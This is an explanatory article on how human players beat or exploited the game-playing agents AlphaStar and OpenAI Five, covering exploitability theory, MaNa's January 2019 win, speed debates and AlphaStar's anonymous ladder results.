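# How human players exploited AlphaStar and OpenAI Five in public play

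## What were AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, and what does it mean to exploit them?

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five were computer programs that learned to play competitive video games well enough to beat professionals. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaStar for the strategy game StarCraft II, and OpenAI built OpenAI Five for the team game Dota 2. In December 2018, AlphaStar won all ten games against two professional StarCraft players, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. A later version reached Grandmaster, the highest league on the game's public ladder. OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0 in April 2019.

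When more people got to play against the two programs, some of them won. MaNa beat a prototype of AlphaStar in a follow-up game, and ladder players occasionally beat the later version. OpenAI opened OpenAI Five to the public for four days in an event called the Arena, where it won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games and lost the other 42 to 29 teams. Every strong player loses sometimes, so a loss by itself means little. It matters much more if the winner had found a way to win that would work again.

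### The two games

StarCraft II, made by Blizzard Entertainment, is a war game usually played between two players. Each starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources. The player uses these for more workers, buildings, research or an army. Resources put into the economy early on are not available for the army, and much of the strategy lies in balancing the two. A player who loses every building loses the game. Each side picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and require different plans. The game runs in real time, with both players continually issuing orders, sometimes to hundreds of units. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. A "fog of war" hides the rest, so they have to send scouts to see what the opponent is doing. AlphaStar's ladder games took about ten minutes, though a game can last an hour.

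In Valve's game Dota 2, two teams of five compete on a square map with bases in opposite corners. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Three paths called lanes, lined with defensive towers, connect the bases. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps constantly march down the lanes. Heroes earn gold by killing creeps and spend it on items that make them stronger. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. Fog of war applies here too. A team that gathers its heroes for one big fight leaves its other lanes thinly guarded.

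Before play begins, the two teams take turns choosing heroes in a phase called the draft. The full game offered 117 heroes at the time, but OpenAI's version allowed 17 and left out the items that let one player control several units at once. A typical game runs about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five's two wins over OG took 38 and 21 minutes.

### What the programs did during a game

Both programs chose their actions using a policy, a trained function that turns what the program has observed so far into probabilities over its next actions. Each policy was a large neural network with a recurrent part, whose internal state carries over from one step to the next. Without that memory, the program could not take into account an enemy army that had moved back into the fog of war.

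At each step, AlphaStar received a coarse map and a list of up to 512 visible units and buildings, with details such as their health and position. Its network combined these with its memory and chose an order one part at a time: the type of action, the units to carry it out, the target, and how long to wait before the next observation. That wait averaged 370 milliseconds, or two to three decisions a second, and a separate limiter allowed at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* puts the number of possible choices at each step at about 10^26.

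That describes the final version, which played on the ladder. Through what DeepMind called a camera interface, it got full detail only for the part of the map inside a movable screen, as a human player does. The version that beat TLO and MaNa in 2018 received the details of every visible unit on the map at once. It also played only one race, Protoss, against Protoss, on a single map, so a result against one version does not necessarily apply to another.

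*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI Five ran five copies of one network, one for each hero. The game runs at 30 frames a second and the program acted on every fourth frame, so each copy made 7.5 decisions a second and about 20,000 in a full game. For each decision, the network took in about 16,000 values and picked one of 8,000 to 80,000 available actions, depending on the hero, compared with around 35 legal moves in chess and about 250 in Go. The program's average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, a little faster than the typical 250 or so for a person responding to something on a screen.

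Hand-written rules, not the network, determined which items the heroes bought, the order in which they improved their abilities, and how the courier that delivers their purchases moved.

Neither AlphaStar nor OpenAI Five searched during play, meaning that they didn't work out possible continuations before choosing a move, as chess and Go programs do. For each action, they made a single pass through the network and drew from the resulting probabilities. OpenAI Five did use search in the draft, before play began. Its drafting program had a table of predicted win probabilities for all 4,900,896 possible pairs of line-ups, and it chose each hero on the assumption that the opponent would answer with the most damaging picks available.

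OpenAI Five's network did contain something resembling a plan. Berner and colleagues trained small additional networks to read predictions out of its memory, including whether a given hero would soon help destroy a given enemy building. When two heroes attacked a tower in the first game against OG, the predictions that they would help destroy it rose, then dropped to zero after human heroes chased them off. The memory therefore held information about what the heroes were likely to do next, but the program had no step that compared that course with the opponent's possible responses.

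The programs also played with fixed weights. A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and fixed weights stay the same during and between games against people. AlphaStar's ladder games used snapshots of the network from set points in training. OpenAI Five's training continued until 22 April 2019, the day after the Arena closed, and Berner and colleagues do not say whether they put newer versions online during the event. But the program trained by playing against itself, so even a newer version would have learned nothing from a human team's win. A human professional who loses to a strange opening prepares for it afterwards. Someone who beat one of these programs could use the same plan against the same policy for as long as that version stayed online.

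DeepMind and OpenAI trained their policies quite differently. DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top 22 percent of the ladder. It then ran league training for 44 days, in which the agents played against a growing population of other agents, including some, called exploiters, that were trained only to find weaknesses. OpenAI used no human games. It started with a network that had no prior training on Dota 2 and trained it for ten months through self-play, where an agent learns from games against current or earlier copies of itself. League training and self-play are both forms of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward for results such as winning, and raises the probability of the actions that earned the reward.

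### Best response and exploitability

Game theory has a standard measure of how vulnerable a fixed policy is. It applies most directly to two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. One-against-one StarCraft is such a game, and so is Dota 2 if each team counts as a single player.

Write P(π, σ) for the probability that an agent with policy π beats an opponent who plays strategy σ, with a draw counting as half a win. The best response to π is the strategy that scores highest against that one policy, or equivalently the σ that makes P(π, σ) as small as possible. It need not be any good against anybody else. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, then measure the agent against the value of the game, v*, which is the win probability that an optimal player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. Exploitability is the shortfall:

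$$E(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\sigma} P(\pi, \sigma)$$

If the two sides have equal chances under perfect play, v* is one half, and the formula can be turned round to look at things from the opponent's chair:

$$E(\pi) = \max_{\sigma} P(\sigma, \pi) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines the quantity in this second way, as what a best-responding adversary wins beyond its share of the game's value. It runs from 0, for a policy no opponent can beat more than half the time, to 0.5, for a policy some opponent beats every time. Real games are not perfectly even. Before any hero had been picked, OpenAI Five estimated that one side of the Dota 2 map had a 53 or 54 percent chance of winning, but averaging over both sides brings the value back to one half.

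In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always throws rock has the highest possible exploitability, 0.5, because paper wins every time. A player who picks each option at random a third of the time has the lowest, 0. Rock-paper-scissors is the textbook example of a non-transitive game, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes as one where A beats B and B beats C, yet A does not beat C. In such a game, no single ranking from weakest to strongest can predict who beats whom. DeepMind's 2019 announcement of the system, *AlphaStar*, likens StarCraft to rock-paper-scissors because StarCraft has no single best strategy.

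Nobody can calculate the exact exploitability of AlphaStar or OpenAI Five, because that requires going through the whole tree of possible games. Timbers and colleagues describe this as barely feasible for a simple form of two-player poker with about 10^14 decision points, and out of reach for Go, with about 10^170. But any opponent who beats the agent more than half the time provides a lower bound, since the best response does at least that well. If a player reliably wins nine games in ten with one approach, the exploitability is at least 0.4.

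When a program's weights are fixed, its policy stops changing. Mathematically, it becomes part of the environment, and its opponent faces a single-player problem, like learning a level in a platform game. Timbers and colleagues use this fact to train programs that look for weaknesses. People can do the same by hand if they get enough attempts.

Exploitability should not be taken as a measure of skill, though. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one ingenious line of play and a program that resigns on the first move are both maximally exploitable, yet nobody would call them equally good. They suggest also asking how hard the winning strategy is to find. In StarCraft and Dota 2, it also matters whether a human can carry out that strategy. A best response that required thousands of perfectly timed clicks would count fully towards exploitability, but no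 human could use it in public play.

### When a loss is an exploit

An exploit is a repeatable way for a player to beat an agent through a specific weakness, without having greater all-round skill. The term is narrower than a win and more practical than a best response. Three tests follow from this definition.

To exploit an agent, a player has to be able to beat it repeatedly. Suppose an agent loses one game in 200 to ordinary opponents, through bad luck or a rare blunder. Such an opponent has one chance in 40,000 of winning two games in a row, so a run of wins by the same player is hard to attribute to luck, while a single win is weak evidence. The conditions of play can prevent this test, as on the StarCraft ladder, where AlphaStar played anonymously against whichever opponents the matchmaking system supplied. Vinyals and colleagues say that these games do not directly measure how well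 the program would hold up under repeated play.

Repeated wins are not enough to show that a player is exploiting an agent, because a better player also wins repeatedly. The wins should also trace back to a particular fault in the agent. For example, if an agent never learned to build anything that detects invisible units, an opponent who sends them will win similar games, with the agent going wrong at the same point in each. The same plan might be mediocre or bad against an agent without that fault. If the opponent wins in many different ways, sometimes by being a little quicker and sometimes by being a little better prepared, it is more likely that the opponent is good at the game.

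An exploit should also work for players who are not stronger than the program overall. The best-documented case comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings but lost to human amateurs, even though KataGo beats professionals. Wang and colleagues were deliberately looking for this kind of result. They write that they would have hesitated to call its wins an attack if their program had simply been a better Go player than KataGo. Human experts later learned the method and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

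For StarCraft and Dota 2, the evidence is rarely this clear, because nobody set up the matches as experiments. One sign of an exploit is that a player who lost to the agent with normal play starts winning after switching to one unusual strategy. Another is that a strategy spreads and starts working for players the agent used to beat. Repeated wins alone are not enough to show an exploit, because world champions who beat an agent five times in a row may have found a fault or may just have played better.

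All this explains how an agent can have an excellent record and a serious weakness at once. Take an invented agent that faces 1,000 different styles of play, all equally common. It wins 99.5 percent of its games against 999 of them and 10 percent against the last. Its average is

$$\frac{999 \times 0.995 + 1 \times 0.10}{1000} \approx 0.994$$

or 99.4 percent. Without the weak spot it would have been 99.5. The flaw costs the agent about a tenth of a percentage point, and yet anyone who knows the right style wins nine games in ten, which makes the exploitability at least 0.4 on a scale that stops at 0.5.

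Random sampling would probably not reveal the weakness. A tester who ran 500 games against randomly drawn opponents would have about a 60% chance of never meeting the style that beats the agent. Over 7,000 games the agent would lose around 41, but about 35 of those would be ordinary losses scattered across the other styles, and only about six would come from the weakness. Researchers who measure exploitability are aware of this problem. For example, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents, and scores its programs against a worst-case adversary.

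The example deliberately matches OpenAI Five's win rate in Arena, but it proves nothing about OpenAI Five. An agent with one serious weakness and an agent with none could both win 99.4 percent of their games, and only the individual games can show which kind OpenAI Five was. The average also depends on how often opponents choose each style. If word of the winning style spreads and one opponent in ten adopts it, the invented agent's win rate falls to about 91 percent. If everyone adopts it, the rate falls to 10 percent, even though the network's weights are the same.

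## How did MaNa beat AlphaStar after losing to it 5-0?

MaNa beat AlphaStar in a single game on 24 January 2019, five weeks after losing to it 5–0. He faced a new version that, unlike the December agents, had to move a camera to see different parts of the map. MaNa kept flying two powerful units into AlphaStar's base, and each time it marched its whole army home to meet them. Meanwhile, he built an army that could beat AlphaStar's, and then he attacked. He may well have found an exploit, as many viewers concluded, but this was only one game, and the new version differed from the earlier ones in several ways.

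### The December matches

TLO played first, on 12 December 2018, and lost all five games. He normally plays Zerg but had to use Protoss, the only race AlphaStar had learned. He prepared with about a hundred practice games, and Synced (2019) reported that he thought his Protoss was below professional level but still in the top percentile of players. On 19 December, after DeepMind had trained its agents for another week, MaNa also lost all five of his games, although he specialises in Protoss and DeepMind counted him among the world's ten strongest Protoss players. Fortune (2019) noted that the results stayed secret until 24 January 2019, when DeepMind presented them on a live stream and MaNa played his extra game.

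DeepMind used a different agent in each of the ten December games. League training had produced hundreds of agents with different styles, and DeepMind drew its line-up from what it calls the Nash distribution of the league. This is the mixture of agents that the others in the league can exploit least, like a random mix of throws in rock-paper-scissors. *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* (Irpan, 2019), a machine-learning researcher's commentary, describes the chosen agents as the five least exploitable.

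This made it very hard for the professionals to learn from their losses. According to Engadget's *DeepMind AI AlphaStar goes 10-1 against top 'StarCraft II' pros* (2019), TLO met a completely different strategy in every game. If he noticed that one agent built too many of some unit, he couldn't use that knowledge, because he never faced that agent again. He and MaNa could only prepare for habits that the agents shared, and with five games each they had little time to find any.

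In an online Q&A after the January game, MaNa said AlphaStar's biggest advantage had been his unfamiliarity with it. In December he had seen it build many structures for producing basic troops and almost none for advanced ones. A human who does this is usually preparing an all-out attack, so he defended heavily and neglected his economy. AlphaStar never fully committed to an attack and always kept its economy working, but MaNa did not realise this during those five games.

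MaNa also misjudged where AlphaStar would attack. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report and discussion thread on the StarCraft site TL.net, includes a viewer's summary of his explanation for the first loss. He had felt safe at the top of a ramp because no professional would attack up it, but AlphaStar did. In the fifth game, AlphaStar's strategy was so odd that he had no idea what was going on.

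### The argument about speed

MaNa also lost battles that his army would normally have won. In the fourth game, his Immortals, which are heavily armoured walkers, fought an army of Stalkers, which are lighter and usually lose to Immortals. AlphaStar split its Stalkers into groups that attacked from three directions, and it controlled all of them at once. The StarCraft community was impressed, but many viewers said no human could have done this, and they began to ask whether AlphaStar had won only because it was faster than the professionals.

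Players measure speed in actions per minute (APM). According to DeepMind, AlphaStar averaged about 280 APM, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. AlphaStar also took an average of 350 milliseconds to respond to what it observed. GamesBeat reported that David Silver, who co-led the project, argued on the stream that AlphaStar's use of fewer actions than a professional indicated that it wasn't winning by clicking faster.

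But an average over a whole game doesn't show how fast a player acts in a fight. Professionals press many keys that achieve nothing, especially early on, when there is little to do. TLO's average was particularly inflated because he used rapid-fire keys that repeat a command. AlphaStar could save its actions for the fighting. Oriol Vinyals, the other leader of the project, said that the agents had a cap of 600 APM over any five seconds, with lower caps over longer periods. That allowed 50 actions in five seconds, and an agent could use most of them within one or two seconds. On 29 January, DeepMind added a clarification to its announcement that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of both players.

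*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019), written for the research group AI Impacts, is the most careful attempt to measure the difference. Korzekwa compared the busiest five-second stretches in replays of MaNa's five losses and of 15 games between professionals. In MaNa's second loss, his peak of 615 actions per minute was higher than AlphaStar's 495. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in a battle that probably won it the game.

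During combat, the professionals mostly peaked at 200 to 350 APM. Korzekwa could not find a clear case above about 450 after allowing for wasted clicks and orders unrelated to fighting. AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of combat on 14 occasions, and more than 500 on six. Its lowest peak in any of its wins against MaNa was just under 500, and it never misclicked. One of the professionals won a game with a combat peak of only 215. Korzekwa separated combat from other activity by eye and says he is no expert at the game, so the numbers are approximate. But the gap is wide, and he concludes that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to affect the match substantially.

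DeepMind drew the opposite conclusion, crediting the wins to better decisions rather than click rate, reaction time or the full view of the map. As evidence, it noted that a version with the camera interface had come close to the full-view version on DeepMind's internal rating. That comparison did not test the effect of speed, and because the rating came from games against other agents, it could not show how much speed or the full view was worth against a person.

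MaNa disagreed with DeepMind too. He called unit control the best part of AlphaStar's game, credited it for the agent's victories, and said AlphaStar had won whenever the two armies were of similar size. AlphaStar still had to run an economy and choose its battles in the December matches, and it did both well enough to reach positions where its speed mattered. But the 5–0 result is weaker evidence of sound strategy than it looks, because an agent that can win fights with the wrong units loses little by building them. A weakness of that kind may stay hidden until the agent loses its advantage in control. The later ladder version had tighter limits, which a professional player approved, according to Vinyals and colleagues.

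### The game on 24 January

The version MaNa played in January was a prototype that used the camera interface and had trained for seven days. Most published accounts of the game come from columnists and forum posters who watched the stream or the replay. They agree on the general course of the game but not on every detail.

Early in the game, AlphaStar raided MaNa's base with Oracles, flying units that are good at killing workers, and did real damage. MaNa could absorb some of it because he had built more workers than professionals usually do, a habit he had picked up from AlphaStar. He answered with a small raid, which one viewer remembered as Adepts and another as two Zealots. Both thought AlphaStar was still ahead afterward, with a much higher income and a stronger army. One of them, posting in *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, thought AlphaStar had more or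 less won by then, though he admitted he did not know this type of match well.

MaNa scouted carefully, partly with Observers, flying scouts that most units can't see. He saw that AlphaStar was relying on Stalkers, so he built Immortals to beat them. This took time because Immortals are expensive, and AlphaStar's army was already large.

MaNa then loaded two Immortals into a Warp Prism, a flying transport, and dropped them in AlphaStar's base while its army was on the way to his base. *Human Ingenuity Beats AI's Machine Precision* (Young, 2019), a column for The Escapist, gives the fullest description of what followed. AlphaStar marched its entire army home. When the army arrived, MaNa picked up the Immortals and flew off. AlphaStar's army set out again, MaNa came back, and the army turned round again. Players call small raids like this harassment, and use them as much to distract an opponent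 as to destroy anything.

Young lists several good ways a human player could have responded: leaving a few units at home, building fixed defences, making one or two flying units to hunt the Warp Prism transport, or ignoring the raid and attacking MaNa's base. AlphaStar did none of these. The obvious flying unit was the Phoenix, which is fast and can shoot other flying units. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* points out that one Phoenix could have killed the Warp Prism, and that AlphaStar instead chased it with three Oracles, which cannot shoot flying units.

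AlphaStar had an army of Stalkers, which can shoot down flying transports like the Warp Prism. But Stalkers travel on foot, while a Warp Prism can fly over cliffs and leave before they come within range. AlphaStar needed to split its army so that some Stalkers would already be waiting when the Warp Prism returned. The poster who thought AlphaStar was winning noticed that it didn't do this even when the Warp Prism was cornered in its main base, and that it was still queuing up another Oracle during the raids.

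When MaNa finally attacked, near AlphaStar's second base, AlphaStar's army seemed to hesitate. MaNa had researched upgrades for his units and AlphaStar had none, though viewers disagreed about which upgrades MaNa had. This time AlphaStar didn't rescue its Stalkers by attacking from three sides, and MaNa's Immortals destroyed them.

### Did the drops win the game?

Young credits MaNa's win to the drops, which held AlphaStar's army back until MaNa had the right units. Irpan likewise wrote that the game showed that AlphaStar could not deal with drops and wasted time walking back and forth across the map. But MaNa seems to have disagreed. On 29 January, a poster called deacon.frost wrote in *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* that MaNa had explained in a YouTube video that the Immortal drop did "NOT" win him the game. The post neither quotes MaNa nor gives his reasons,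 so it is weak evidence on its own.

MaNa's written answers after the game make it more believable that AlphaStar lost because it brought Stalkers to a fight with Immortals. Asked for the worst aspect of AlphaStar's play, he named its stubborn reluctance to move on to more advanced units and did not mention drops. He said it was so convinced it could win with basic units that it made hardly anything else, and that this finally failed in the exhibition game. If this explanation is right, AlphaStar might have lost in much the same way without the Warp Prism.

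The two explanations are easier to reconcile than they sound. The drops gained MaNa time, but nobody claims that the two dropped Immortals killed enough to decide the game, and Young himself thought AlphaStar could have ignored them and been fine. The delay saved MaNa if AlphaStar's army could otherwise have broken his defences during those minutes, but it only made a likely win safer if he already had enough Immortals to hold. The accounts that put AlphaStar ahead before the raids support the first possibility, but they come from spectators, who were far worse judges of the position than MaNa. Some of them went mainly by income and army size, and an army of Stalkers is worth less than its size suggests against Immortals.

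AlphaStar made two mistakes in this game, both by failing to change a plan that had stopped working. It answered a small raid with its whole army, and it kept building Stalkers and Oracles when it needed something else. Its choice of units did more to lose the final battle, and its response to the raid gave MaNa extra time to exploit that choice.

### Camera, training, experience and luck

DeepMind changed more than one thing between December and January, which makes AlphaStar's loss hard to explain. When asked about it, Silver said that MaNa seemed to have found and exploited a weakness, but that it was hard to know whether the weakness came from the camera, the shorter training, the opponents the agent had trained against or something else.

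The camera restriction, which many viewers blamed for the loss, may have made it harder for AlphaStar to control two groups well, but it didn't force the agent to send all its units. The January agent had to look at one place at a time and remember the rest. Korzekwa noticed that it seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to split its forces. This fits the viewers' explanation, as does the lack of another three-sided Stalker attack. But human players have to use a camera too, and they still leave a few units at home. Young doubted that the restriction was the reason for the loss.

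Korzekwa also suspected that the prototype camera agent had trained too little, though DeepMind's ratings put it about level with the agents that had won 5–0. It had trained for seven days, about as long as the agents that beat TLO, which during training lost 94 percent of their games against the agents that later beat MaNa. That comparison suggests MaNa faced a much weaker opponent. But DeepMind's chart of the league's progress places the agents that beat TLO at about 5,500 MMR, the ladder's measure of skill, and those that beat MaNa at nearly 7,000. The camera agent passed 7,000 in its seven days, presumably because it had a strong league to train against from the start.

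That rating has the same limitation that weakened DeepMind's argument about the December wins. It came from games inside the league, so it reflects only the weaknesses that other agents exploited. An agent could reach 7,000 without learning how to respond to two Immortals being flown in and out of its base if no other agent ever attacked it that way.

If the flaw came from the league, the December agents should have had it too, and there is some sign that they did. TLO, who had reviewed all ten replays with MaNa, said the agents he had seen would often pull back a large part of their army to deal with a small amount of harassment, though he may also have had the January game in mind. But a viewer in the TL.net thread saw AlphaStar leave Stalkers among its workers to protect them and send Phoenixes after a Warp Prism, which suggests that at least some agents had learned parts of the right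 response. Each agent had its own style, so the one MaNa played in January may just have been bad at responding to harassment.

MaNa also knew more about AlphaStar by January. He had played five games against it and learned that it would attack up ramps, that its early aggression was not all-or-nothing, and that it tended to build masses of basic units. He had never played this particular agent, but the agents shared these habits, which were what he had most needed to know in December. After those losses, he told DeepMind he had realised how much his own play relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions. The drops suggest that he could exploit AlphaStar's reactions too.

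Finally, he may have been lucky. Suppose MaNa had a one-in-six chance of winning any game against AlphaStar, with no special trick. The probability that he would win exactly one game out of six is

$$6 \times \frac{1}{6} \times \left(\frac{5}{6}\right)^5 \approx 0.40$$

so a 5–1 record is just what an ordinary underdog might produce. One poster in *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* still expected AlphaStar to win six or seven games out of ten against MaNa, even with the camera. If that was right, there was nothing surprising about a single loss. The score alone cannot separate luck from an exploit.

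### Was it an exploit?

The game itself suggests that MaNa exploited a weakness. AlphaStar made the same mistake several times in a few minutes in response to the same provocation, and MaNa could trigger it whenever he liked, which an exploit explains better than luck does. AlphaStar also lost because of particular faults, the mass retreat and the failure to change units, rather than because MaNa was slightly better at everything. This is about as much evidence of a specific weakness as a single game can provide.

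MaNa also fairly clearly did not need to be the stronger player overall. He had lost 5–0 to agents with ratings similar to the January prototype's, and he was behind for much of the January game. The comparison is imperfect because the December agents had the full view of the map, and he never played the prototype in a normal game without drops. A test of the method by a weaker player would have been much better evidence, but nobody weaker than MaNa tried it against the prototype.

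MaNa beat the prototype only once, so nobody established that his Warp Prism drops were a repeatable way to win. The drops made AlphaStar's army turn back and waste time several times, but all within one game. In another game, the prototype might have opened with a different attack and beaten him before he had a Warp Prism. It might equally have fallen for the drops ten games in a row, since its weights were fixed.

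Irpan wrote that several of his friends wanted to see a professional play many games against one AlphaStar agent, to find out how soon a person could learn to exploit it. He wanted to see this too, but predicted that DeepMind would keep using a different agent for every game.

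## What did AlphaStar's anonymous ladder games show?

The ladder games showed that AlphaStar could beat most strong players who did not know they were facing it. It played anonymously on StarCraft II's European ladder in the summer of 2019, and its final version reached Grandmaster with all three races. That version lost 29 of its 90 games, and about half of those losses came after opponents put up buildings right next to its base for an early attack. DeepMind designed the test to measure AlphaStar's strength against people who had no chance to study it, so the ratings are weak evidence of how it would have done against someone who could keep trying to beat it.

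### How the test worked

Players on the European server could opt in, and most did. They knew they might meet AlphaStar but not when, because it used anonymous account names, as many human players do. AlphaStar also had no information about who its opponents were. Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, matched it with opponents by rating and chose the maps.

AlphaStar played on only four of the ladder's seven maps. According to Vinyals and colleagues, Blizzard had changed the map selection a few weeks earlier, and DeepMind kept to the maps AlphaStar already knew instead of retraining it. This was a small concession, since human players can also limit themselves to as few as four maps.

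AlphaStar now played with the camera interface and the tighter limit on its actions. It knew little about enemy units outside the camera's view beyond their location and owner. TLO, who had lost to the first version and then advised DeepMind on making the games fair, wrote that the new version had precise control but did not feel superhuman, and that it no longer caught everything when he did several things at once.

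Liu (2021) is more critical in *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, which reviews all 90 replays of the final version and includes a table of every game. He calls AlphaStar's camera fake because the agent could still select its own units anywhere on the map. The Protoss agent averaged 182 effective actions a minute, a count that excludes clicks that change nothing, while its opponents averaged 154. Camera movements made up about half of the human players' recorded operations but only a third of AlphaStar's. From these figures, Liu estimates that AlphaStar made 58 percent more useful actions other than camera movements. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge the unit-selection advantage but say AlphaStar did not seem to exploit it. The final version depended much less on speed than the one that beat MaNa 5–0, but some of its rating probably still came from accurate clicking.

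DeepMind tested three snapshots of AlphaStar, with a separate agent for each race. AlphaStar Supervised had only learned to imitate human games. AlphaStar Mid also had 27 days of league training, and AlphaStar Final had the full 44 days. Supervised and Final each played 30 games per race, and Mid played 60 per race. DeepMind published all 360 replays. People who discuss "the ladder version" do not always say which snapshot they mean. For example, a Reddit clip that commentators used to judge AlphaStar's skill turned out to be from a Mid game.

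### Ratings and records

AlphaStar Supervised averaged 3,699 MMR, better than 84 percent of ranked players. Mid reached the top 0.5 percent. Final was rated above 99.8 percent, so fewer than 200 of the server's about 90,000 ranked players were rated higher.

DeepMind did not publish a simple win–loss table for Final, but forum users counted the replays and got 25 wins in 30 games for Protoss and 18 in 30 each for Terran and Zerg. The results in Liu's tables add up to the same totals. One of the Protoss wins hardly counts, because the opponent quit a second after the game began.

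| Agent | Rating (MMR) | Wins–losses | 95% interval for win rate | Against Grandmasters | Against Masters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25–5 | 66–93% | 11–3 | 14–1 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18–12 | 42–75% | 5–10 | 13–1 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18–12 | 42–75% | 7–6 | 11–5 |

Master is the league just below Grandmaster. Each agent also lost one game to an unranked player, so the last two columns do not add up to 30. The intervals use Wilson's method, a standard formula for small samples, and they are wide. Neither the Terran nor the Zerg results alone can rule out that the agent would lose more often than it won against the same mix of opponents.

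Overall, AlphaStar Final won 38 of 45 games (84 percent) against Masters, but only 23 of 42 (55 percent) against Grandmasters. The Terran agent lost two-thirds of its games against Grandmasters. These results suggest that AlphaStar Final belonged in the top league but did not dominate it.

To turn the results into ratings, DeepMind used the formula behind Blizzard's own system. If a player has rating r and the opponent has rating r_i, then

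$$P(\text{win}) = \Phi\left(\frac{r - r_i}{568}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies to the left of a given point. The number 568 determines how much a rating advantage raises the chance of winning. It combines the normal variation in two players' performance with a little uncertainty about their ratings. If the Protoss agent, rated 6,275, plays someone rated 6,000, the gap is 275 points. Dividing 275 by 568 gives about 0.48, and Φ(0.48) is about 0.69, so AlphaStar's predicted chance of winning is about 69 percent.

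DeepMind estimated each agent's rating by finding the one that made its actual results most likely. The Terran and Zerg agents won equally often, but Terran was rated 213 points higher because it had faced stronger opponents. As a check, DeepMind applied the method to TLO's latest 200 games and got 6,334, two points below the rating Battle.net reported. That put TLO slightly above all three agents. But each agent had played only 30 games, and the win-rate intervals correspond to an uncertainty of roughly 250 to 300 points in either direction.

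The formula also assumes that only the difference in rating matters, so it doesn't account for an opponent who is weaker overall but knows a plan that works against one particular player. Vinyals and colleagues found that AlphaStar's results followed the formula closely, as those of top human players do. This supports using the rating to predict more games of the same kind, but the rating could hide a weak spot, as any average can.

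In *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions*, Irpan (2019) recalled that in July he had expected AlphaStar to beat everyone in blind games, and called that prediction "rather decidedly wrong". He thought he had read too much into the announcement because DeepMind usually went public only when it was sure of a result. He saw a rough consensus that AlphaStar had clear gaps in its knowledge of the game but won anyway through very good mechanics.

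### Why DeepMind hid AlphaStar's identity

Korzekwa reported that players tried to work out whether they had faced AlphaStar and posted replays they found suspicious. Forum users were spotting it on the ladder in July and August. Vinyals and colleagues do not say how players recognised it, but its repetitive play would have been a good clue. AlphaStar Final's Protoss agent built Adepts and then Oracles in all 27 games where Liu could identify its strategy. AlphaStar Mid may have been just as repetitive, but Liu did not analyse its games.

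The Mid agents lost their anonymity after 50 games, and DeepMind stopped that test while their ratings were still rising. For Final, DeepMind spread the games over several accounts, which let it run games in parallel and made the agents harder to recognise. It gave each new account a random starting rating from a range based on Mid's results, so the agents met strong opponents straight away.

The secrecy made sense if the goal was a fair rating. Players who recognise AlphaStar can look up its games, prepare for its favourite opening or try something strange. Its win rate would then depend on how much its opponents had learned, and might keep falling during the test. Vinyals and colleagues write that they set up the games this way to estimate AlphaStar's strength under roughly constant conditions, and that the games "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under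 repeated play".

The most important limitation of the ladder results is that DeepMind ended the test when players began to recognise AlphaStar Mid, which also ended their chance to look for exploits. The Grandmaster ratings are good evidence that an unprepared opponent would struggle, but a player who had found a reliable way to win would have had little chance to use it again.

The final version might have been easier to study than the December agents, because DeepMind used one network per race instead of a different agent for every game. But people could study its habits from the published replays only after the test was over.

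### Attacks built next to AlphaStar's base

Liu's descriptions of the games offer a rough way around this problem. If AlphaStar had a serious weakness, several opponents might have found it independently, even if none of them got a second game.

One kind of attack that stands out is constructing buildings near the opponent's base to attack it. The best-known example is the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player secretly builds a Pylon for power and then Photon Cannons beside the opponent's base. These cannons are fixed gun turrets meant for defence, but here they shoot at the enemy's workers and buildings. In their versions of the attack, Terran players use bunkers or barracks and Zerg players use Spine Crawlers. A good player can usually stop the attack by spotting it early and destroying the first buildings before they are finished.

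By a count of Liu's descriptions, opponents attacked AlphaStar Final in this way in 18 games and won 14 of them. AlphaStar won 57 of the other 72. The opponents' skill does not fully explain this difference, because it also appears in games against Masters, whom AlphaStar usually beat easily. AlphaStar won four of the eight games in which a Master attacked it this way and 34 of the other 37 games against Masters. It lost all nine games in which a Grandmaster attacked it this way.

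The Zerg agent did worst, losing seven of its eight games of this type. Because it was one fixed policy, seven losses to similar plans look much more like a repeatable weakness than unrelated accidents. In one loss, a Protoss player in the Master league put cannons at the agent's second base. Liu writes that AlphaStar could not handle another cannon rush there, and that many of its workers ran about and died.

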